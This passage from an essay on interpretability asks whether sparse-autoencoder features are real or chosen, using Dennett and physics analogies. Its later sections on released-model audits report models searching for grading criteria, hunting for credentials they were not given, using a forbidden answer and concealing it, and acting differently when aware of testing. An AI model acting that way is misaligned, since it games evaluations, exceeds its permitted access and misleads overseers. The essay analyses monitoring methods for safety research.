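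The test has to count the size of the naming system as well as the length of the descriptions. A lookup table with a latent for every possible text of a fixed length gives short descriptions, but it fails once its enormous dictionary is included. Dennett discusses a similar case. One could "describe" six pictures by calling them A to F, but a system with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots would need names 900 bits long. The philosopher James McAllister names a further criterion of Dennett's, projectability, which means that a real pattern continues to hold in new cases, so a table that covers only old texts fails this criterion too.

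Causation is a harder problem for Dennett. He holds that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has discovered a causal power, which experimenters can test by changing the relevant variables. In Li and colleagues' question-forming models, the attention pattern predicted the rule, but ablating the heads did not change the rule. So a pattern can be real in Dennett's sense even if the network does not use it to produce the behaviour it predicts. To show that the network uses a pattern, an analyst needs interventions as well as a short description.

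Dennett also considered cases where two real patterns conflict. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations of a person's beliefs to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which express the same facts in different numbers. Dennett thought that rival interpretations could also make different predictions. Two interpreters might usually agree about what a woman named Ella will do but sometimes disagree, for example about whether she will order steak or lobster. If each is right about equally often, and neither can improve by studying the other's successes, Dennett held that no further fact makes one interpretation the true account of her beliefs.

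Two decompositions of a network can be related in either of these ways. A formula converts one pair of axes for a plane into another without loss, as with the temperature scales, so the choice between them doesn't matter. Two SAEs trained from different seeds are more like the interpretations of Ella, because no exact formula connects them and each may reconstruct some activations better than the other. The choice between them therefore affects which errors an analyst will make.

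### Where features resemble particles

In both physics and interpretability, the form of a theory determines its basic units. A physicist who writes a Lagrangian with quark fields gets quarks as elementary particles. An analyst who writes activations as sparse sums of directions gets those directions as units, and one who writes weight matrices as sums of rank-one matrices gets the rank-one matrices. Evidence still constrains the choice in both fields. A theory with pions and nucleons as its basic particles fails at high energies, and a sparse dictionary can fail to reconstruct activations or to predict the results of interventions.

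Resolution matters in both fields, although a network has no obvious scale. In a crystal, the spacing between atoms sets a natural limit to the detail. *Renormalization Redux*, an essay on applying field theory to neural networks, gives several candidates for the corresponding limit in a network. One group of theorists treats moving from layer to layer as a change of scale, while another relates scale to the resolution of the input. Dictionary size is another candidate, and nobody has shown that these scales agree.

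Some quantities are also the same in every equivalent description. In dual theories, these include the particles' masses and how they scatter. In a network, they include the outputs, the effect of replacing the contents of a whole subspace, and whether some weighted sum of an activation's numbers predicts a given property. Structural realists, who think that science discovers relations more reliably than objects, would treat such quantities as the best guide to what is real. *How do we Recognize Structural Realism?* describes a version of this view in which the real things are structures that survive when one theory replaces another. Its proponents call these structures real patterns, after Dennett. This version resembles the shared-core reading of dualities.

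*Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) finds something similar in interpretability research that treats a network as a graph of circuits and plays down the individual units. But the shared quantities may not be enough for an analyst. An analyst can use them to establish that a plane in activation space matters, but not whether French and recipes are the right axes for it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

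**Nothing in the network is hidden.** Physicists do not know what, if anything, lies beneath quarks, whereas an analyst can read every weight in a network. Dennett's example of a world with nothing hidden is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. A pattern of five "on" cells, called a glider, moves diagonally across the grid, although the cells themselves stay in place. Someone who knows the rule can calculate every future state and still wonder whether gliders are real.

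Phonons, the units of vibration in a solid, are a closer physical parallel to features than quarks are. Consider a ring of atoms of mass *m*, spaced a distance *a* apart and joined by springs of stiffness *k*. If uₙ is the displacement of atom *n*, then

m d²uₙ/dt² = k(uₙ₊₁ − 2uₙ + uₙ₋₁)

Every possible motion of the ring is a sum of waves that do not affect each other. A wave with wavenumber *q* (2π divided by the wavelength) has the frequency

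ω = 2√(k/m) |sin(qa/2)|

In quantum mechanics, the energy of each wave comes in units of ħω, called phonons. Phonons are not on the list of atoms and springs, but physicists do not invent them, since they follow from the equation. The springs in a real solid are not ideal, so phonons are only approximately independent.

Even here, physicists choose part of the decomposition. Waves with wavenumbers *q* and −*q* travel in opposite directions at the same frequency, and two standing waves describe the same motions equally well. If a heavier atom replaces one of the originals, one standing wave can be still at that atom and keep its frequency, while the frequency of the other falls. This gives physicists a reason to prefer the standing waves. In a network, a later layer that reads only one direction in a plane would similarly give an analyst a reason to choose axes along and across that direction.

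Phonons show that a part can be real without being fundamental. But physicists derive phonons from a known equation, and no one has an equation for deriving features from a network's weights. In a comment on *Renormalization Redux*, a co-author hopes for a method like the one physicists use for impure metals, which treats a few impurities individually and the rest of the material as a smooth background. In a network, this would mean treating individually the few circuits that matter for a particular behaviour and describing everything else statistically.

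Dualities such as the one between the sine-Gordon and Thirring models are a poor argument for treating rival SAEs as equally correct. Those models agree exactly about everything they share, whereas two SAEs for the same layer agree only roughly, and each leaves something out, as the loss of performance in GPT-4 showed. Most rival dictionaries are not exactly equivalent, so further evidence could settle some of their disagreements.

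**Features have meanings.** Unlike an electron, a feature is supposed to represent something, such as French. Williams and colleagues note that even if everyone agreed on a direction, we would still need a theory of what makes it represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. When a reader of Smith's essay compared features to the quasiparticles of solid-state physics, Smith replied that philosophers of mind and language work on this problem in a way that physicists don't.

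Whether parts are discovered or chosen may depend on where in the network one looks. In small Pythia models, Smith studied latents that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence. However, the texts that most strongly activated these latents suggested narrower roles. An analyst could therefore identify the right direction but label it incorrectly.

**Networks can be copied, retrained and edited.** Researchers can train 270 networks for the same task, randomise one as a control, or change a single weight in an exact copy. They can also build networks whose parts are easier to find, which Sharkey and colleagues call "pre-carved". These methods allow tests of realism that have no counterpart in particle physics, because physicists cannot restart the universe from different initial conditions. However, a finding about one network may not hold for another, whereas every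 electron has the same mass and charge.

### Larger autoencoders and larger accelerators

In a footnote, Peng and colleagues say that training larger SAEs is "something like" building larger particle accelerators, because both should reveal more fundamental units. Larger accelerators have produced heavy particles that nobody had seen before, and have also shown that familiar particles such as the proton have internal structure.

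Peng and colleagues' theory has a counterpart for each. As an SAE grows, it should add rarer atoms to the common ones it already has and split up "molecules", which are latents that blend several atoms. In their Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents, for example, one latent responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. The SAE with 131,072 latents has separate latents for these.

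The comparison holds only if the atoms exist, and Peng and colleagues postulate that they do. Between 60% and 70% of a small SAE's latents persist in all larger ones, which supports the postulate but does not show that the largest SAE's latents are atoms.

The analyst must also set the sparsity correctly, but nobody knows how many atoms a language model uses for a text, whereas physicists know the energy of their beams. A latent that appears in a larger SAE may come from a looser limit on activity rather than from the larger dictionary, as the case of the general "a" latent showed.

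Another condition concerns the order in which units appear. The energy needed to produce a particle depends on its mass, which is the same in every laboratory, whereas the dictionary size needed to find an atom depends on how common it is in the training texts the analyst chose. Legal atoms should appear in small SAEs trained on legal documents, but might appear only in very large ones trained on recipes. SAE size therefore measures how far the analyst has gone down a list of concepts ordered by frequency, and that order depends on the texts.

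Different laboratories should also find the same units. Peng and colleagues suggest that different models might share a set of "platonic atoms", and that larger models learn more of them. They compared their largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs by when the latents were active. About 11,000 latents, or roughly 8% of each dictionary, matched at a correlation of 0.7, and about 27,000, or 21%, matched at 0.5. This is a substantial overlap between models from different developers, but far less than the agreement physicists expect about electrons. The low figures do not refute the theory, since the two models may have learned different atoms and the SAEs may have missed some that they share.

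The most important condition is that the finer units explain something the coarser ones get wrong, as quarks do at energies where the theory of pions fails. For the "transform" latent, an analyst could edit only the narrower latent for the films and check whether this changes what the model writes about the films but not about mathematics. If it does, and editing the broad latent cannot do the same, the split has revealed a distinction the model uses. Peng and colleagues' embedding models do not write text, so this test would need a different kind of model.

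An accelerator search can be informative even when it finds nothing new. The CMS search found no structure inside quarks, which excluded certain kinds of structure up to a stated energy. The user of an SAE could make a similar statement if they knew it had found every atom above a certain frequency. Peng and colleagues' recovery principle has this form, but its threshold depends on an unknown constant and on the total frequency of the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary, so no one can yet calculate the threshold for a real model.

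## What a claim to have decomposed a model can mean

Researchers who say that they have decomposed a model may mean only that a list of parts rebuilds its activations. They may also mean that the list is complete, or even that it is the only correct one. Four different claims can be involved:

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The parts add up to the activations, within a stated error | The error on new texts, and the model's prediction loss when it runs on the reconstructions |
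| Causal | Changing a part changes behaviour as its description predicts | Interventions on new inputs, compared with equally large changes in other directions |
| Completeness | The list leaves out nothing that the network represents | A limit on what the unexplained remainder could contain |
| Uniqueness | No other list would do as well | A uniqueness theorem whose conditions hold for this network, or the failure of serious rivals |

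Each claim is generally harder to establish than the one above it, but one can be true when another is false. A single latent may have a well-tested effect even if its dictionary reconstructs activations badly. A list may also be complete without being the only complete one.

If parts are theory-relative, the reconstruction and causal claims are unaffected, because each is about a particular dictionary or direction and what happens when someone uses it. The completeness claim makes sense only if the analyst specifies the form of the parts and the error allowed. For example, a list of every direction that is active in at least one text in a thousand could be complete, but "every part" has no definite meaning. The uniqueness claim applies only to parts of one form, much as quarks are elementary in the Standard Model but not in every accurate theory.

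### Early hopes and the 2023 announcement

The most ambitious early proposal was to identify and list every feature in a model, a hope that Paulo and Belrose trace to Elhage and colleagues in 2022. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) explains how such a list might help with safety by establishing statements that cover every possible input, such as "a model will never lie". Machine learning researchers usually measure averages instead. If a model tells no lies on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts of one kind, they can be 95% confident that it lies on less than about 0.03% of such prompts, but they learn much less about other kinds.

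Olah suggested that a complete set of features might let researchers check the features instead of every input. He called the idea vague and highly speculative, and thought it would require solving superposition and making the methods work on very large models. A model needs a feature for lying to follow a detective story, so finding one would not alone be alarming. Researchers would have to show that no such feature takes part in the circuits that produce the model's own statements to users.

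Paulo and Belrose think this hope presupposes a single objective decomposition. Smith similarly argued in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that checking every feature for safety implies some version of the hypothesis he was criticising. Strictly, though, any complete list would do, unique or not, if people could understand every entry and trace its effects. That condition is still demanding, because a scrambled dictionary can be as complete as the original, and nobody could tell which of its entries were involved in lying.

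Anthropic made a more modest claim when it announced *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023. It wrote that it had decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The claim covered one layer of a small transformer, not a whole language model. A blinded human evaluator found the features much more interpretable than the neurons, and artificially activating a feature changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways. These results support the causal claim for the features tested and Anthropic's statement that features are better units of analysis than neurons.

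Anthropic did not claim in the announcement that its decomposition was the only one possible, which would have fitted poorly with its description of dictionary size as a knob for changing the resolution. But it did write that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". That was reasonable if the goal was to find many interpretable parts in larger models, but too optimistic if the goal was to list them all, because nobody had established what a complete list would be.

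### Why absence is harder to show than presence

Suppose an SAE has a latent that is active when a model deceives its user, and that adding the latent's direction *d* to an activation *x* makes deception more common. The analyst has compared two outputs:

N(x + αd) and N(x)

Here *N* is the rest of the network and α is the amount added. A dictionary appears in neither expression. Another SAE might represent *d* as a mixture of three latents, but adding the same vector would have the same effect. Deleting a latent depends more on the dictionary, because the encoder determines how much to subtract.

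Evidence that a model represents deception can therefore remain valid under a different decomposition. The analyst may still have mislabelled the latent, which might respond to any text about deception, including fiction. Testing it on new texts of both kinds would help settle this.

Finding no such latent is weaker evidence, and how weak depends on how likely the search was to find the feature if it existed. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has a deception feature. If the search would find an existing feature 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 5%. If it would find one only 30% of the time, the probability falls only to about 41%. Since separate training runs often share fewer than half their latents, a search through one dictionary could easily miss a rare feature.

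A good reconstruction score does not rule this out. Suppose that the activations at one layer have a total variance of 100, and that an SAE explains 90% of it, leaving 10. Suppose also that a deception feature is active on one token in 10,000, with a strength of 5. It contributes about

0.0001 × 5² = 0.0025

to the variance, or one part in 4,000 of what the SAE leaves unexplained. The remainder could contain 4,000 uncorrelated features of this size. Even if the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance, there would still be room for 40.

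When the feature is active, its squared strength of 25 is a quarter of activations' average squared distance from their mean, so later layers could easily respond to it. It contributes little to the average error only because it is rare. An analyst who examined the error token by token would have a better chance of noticing it. If the missing feature is unrelated to the rest of the error, the squared error rises from about 10 to about 35 on the tokens where the feature is active. The analyst could also run the model on the SAE's reconstructions. If the model then stopped deceiving people, the SAE had probably left out something that the behaviour required.

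But even perfect reconstruction would not show that a feature is absent. In the toy example of the French recipe, latents for d₁ and d₂ can rebuild every activation exactly without a latent for d₃, the recipe direction. If d₃ stood for deception, an analyst reading descriptions of the two latents would not find it. Someone with labelled examples of deception might still find d₃ by training a probe, which needs no dictionary. So to argue that a feature is absent, an analyst needs both a small remainder and a reason to think the feature would appear as a single latent.

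### Audits of released models

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, was the company's first system card to include tests based on mechanistic interpretability. In the 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described SAE features and related methods as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". This description does not imply that the decomposition is complete or unique.

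In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported using SAE latents to monitor training on a large scale. It trained an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. It then used pairs of contrasting texts to identify latents for a prepared list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested. During training, it regularly sampled transcripts of the model's work and flagged those where the activation of one of these latents exceeded the 99th percentile of a comparison set. An automated system removed uninteresting cases, such as fiction about deception, and people read the most worrying of the rest.

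A flagged transcript means little on its own, because if Anthropic had monitored 50 independent latents, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would have exceeded the threshold for at least one. The evidence comes from what reviewers found in the transcripts. In one, a latent labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched for files about how its task would be scored, and the model eventually found the grading criteria. Reviewers could confirm the search by reading the model's commands, whether or not the latent was an indivisible part of the model.

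Anthropic's steering experiments show why the causal claim includes the words "as its description predicts". In another transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. A latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Strengthening it made the model more likely to refuse the task as unsafe, although the label suggests that this would encourage the search. Weakening it also reduced the search, but the model then carried on with the task by ordinary means. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. The latent affects behaviour, but its label was not enough to predict how.

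The same card contains an inference from the absence of active latents. The model had been told not to read certain database records, which held the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer, and used it without saying so. Anthropic noted that no concerning latents were active when the model wrote the search, and took this as a sign that the search was "genuinely accidental". The inference has some support, because latents for cheating became active as soon as the answer appeared, so the SAE could detect something relevant in that transcript. But a plan to look at the answer might involve different latents, or be in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The evidence that the model later hid its cheating is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the search was an accident.

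Anthropic was more careful about the credential search. It wrote that its methods gave no clear evidence that the model knew its actions were wrong, but it did not conclude that the model lacked this knowledge. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic again made a positive claim, that its analyses indicated the model was aware that some of its destructive actions were transgressive. If "aware" means more than that the model represents the action as forbidden, a latent cannot establish it.

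Anthropic relies on several kinds of evidence for its broadest claims about absence. In a February 2026 risk report, it argued that its models were unable to undermine its safety tests, and labelled the interpretability part of this argument "exploratory". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", where misalignment means, roughly, harmful tendencies that the developers did not intend. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models and of training processes deliberately designed to cause problems, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its tests of those models. Unlike the plan Olah described in 2023, this argument does not require a complete list of features.

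### Google DeepMind's turn to practical tests

*Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, a 2025 progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the team made SAE research a lower priority after testing whether SAEs helped with practical tasks. These results count against SAEs as tools for the tasks tested, but they do not show that the latents are unreal. A correct list of parts can be useless for a particular job, as a list of quarks is for forecasting the weather.

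*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting, steering and reading a model's written reasoning, and designing more complex ones only if these fail. It also recommends measuring progress on proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of this proposal, gives figures for a steering experiment that Nanda had cited. After researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, the model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8%.

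*Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the new approach but raises the serious objection that the team did not explain how researchers would notice that a proxy task no longer tracked the real goal. The 8% figure is itself a proxy for how the model would behave outside a test. Anthropic found a modest effect of the same kind in Claude Opus 4.6, and Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes two possible explanations from the company. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests. Or asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also ask in real use and behave just as well. Mowshowitz thought testing which explanation is right should not be very difficult.

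The strongest defence of SAEs is that a tool need not find unique parts to be useful. Paulo and Belrose, whose experiments showed how much dictionaries vary with the seed, recommend treating an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than an exhaustive list. This approach works well for monitoring. If a latent leads a reviewer to a transcript in which a model cheated, the discovery is just as useful even if another SAE has different latents. The other SAE might also find cases that the first one missed, which is a practical reason to use several.

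The defence does not cover transcripts that none of the SAE's latents flag. A company could use an SAE successfully for years to find bad behaviour and still not know how much it was missing. Barez and colleagues include false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

### A logic of inference

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) sets out rules for moving from experimental results to claims about mechanisms. It treats SAE features as one possible decomposition among several, and draws on neuroscience, where researchers have faced similar problems for decades.

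Every result depends partly on how researchers measure it. The outcome of activation patching, for example, can change with how the analyst corrupts the input and scores the output. An analyst should also treat the chosen unit, such as a neuron or an SAE feature, as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read information about a task from the activity of many neurons after excluding every neuron that responded selectively to that information. A study limited to selective neurons would have missed the information carried by the others.

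Hu, Jiang and colleagues then distinguish information that a system merely contains from information it uses, and both from the role that a part plays. Zebra finches illustrate the last distinction. Temporarily silencing a certain brain region disrupts the birds' song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so its effect is a poor guide to what the silenced region does. To identify a part's role, an analyst should predict which quantities an intervention will change and which it will not. The "unsafe and risky code" latent shows the need for such predictions.

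Next, the analyst tests how the parts depend on each other. In mice preparing to move, researchers silenced a region in one half of the brain, and its normal activity soon returned. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not return before the planned movement. The two halves therefore seem to back each other up, which researchers could not have established by testing one half alone. Finally, the analyst looks for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and models, and uses it to reconsider the choice of unit. If individual latents change from seed to seed but the space they span does not, the space may be the better unit.

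This procedure looks for stable structure rather than uniquely correct parts, so it suits theory-relative parts well. It helps less with completeness. Hu, Jiang and colleagues advise checking whether a proposed unit is sufficient to explain a particular behaviour, but they give no test for whether a list of units covers everything a model represents. Their paper contains no new experiments, so nobody yet knows how much the rules would improve interpretability research.

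### What a decomposition claim should state

Other researchers can judge a decomposition only if they know what its authors divided and how. A claim should therefore state:

- the object decomposed, including the version of the model, the layer, and whether the parts describe activations or weights;
- the form assumed for the parts, such as sparse sums of directions, curves or rank-one matrices;
- the resolution, including the dictionary size and the number of parts that can be active at once;
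- the data used to find the parts and to test them;
- the error left over, both on average and on the worst tokens, and its effect on the model's predictions;
- the agreement under changes of seed, dictionary size and method, together with the rule for deciding that two parts match.

The version of the model matters because a result from one snapshot may not apply to the released model. Anthropic found that the effects of individual latents in Mythos Preview often changed over the later stages of training. Anthropic's summary of methods gives the SAE's approximate layer and the stage of training, but not the dictionary size, the reconstruction error or the agreement between runs. Readers can therefore assess the incidents the SAE helped to find, but not how many it is likely to have missed.
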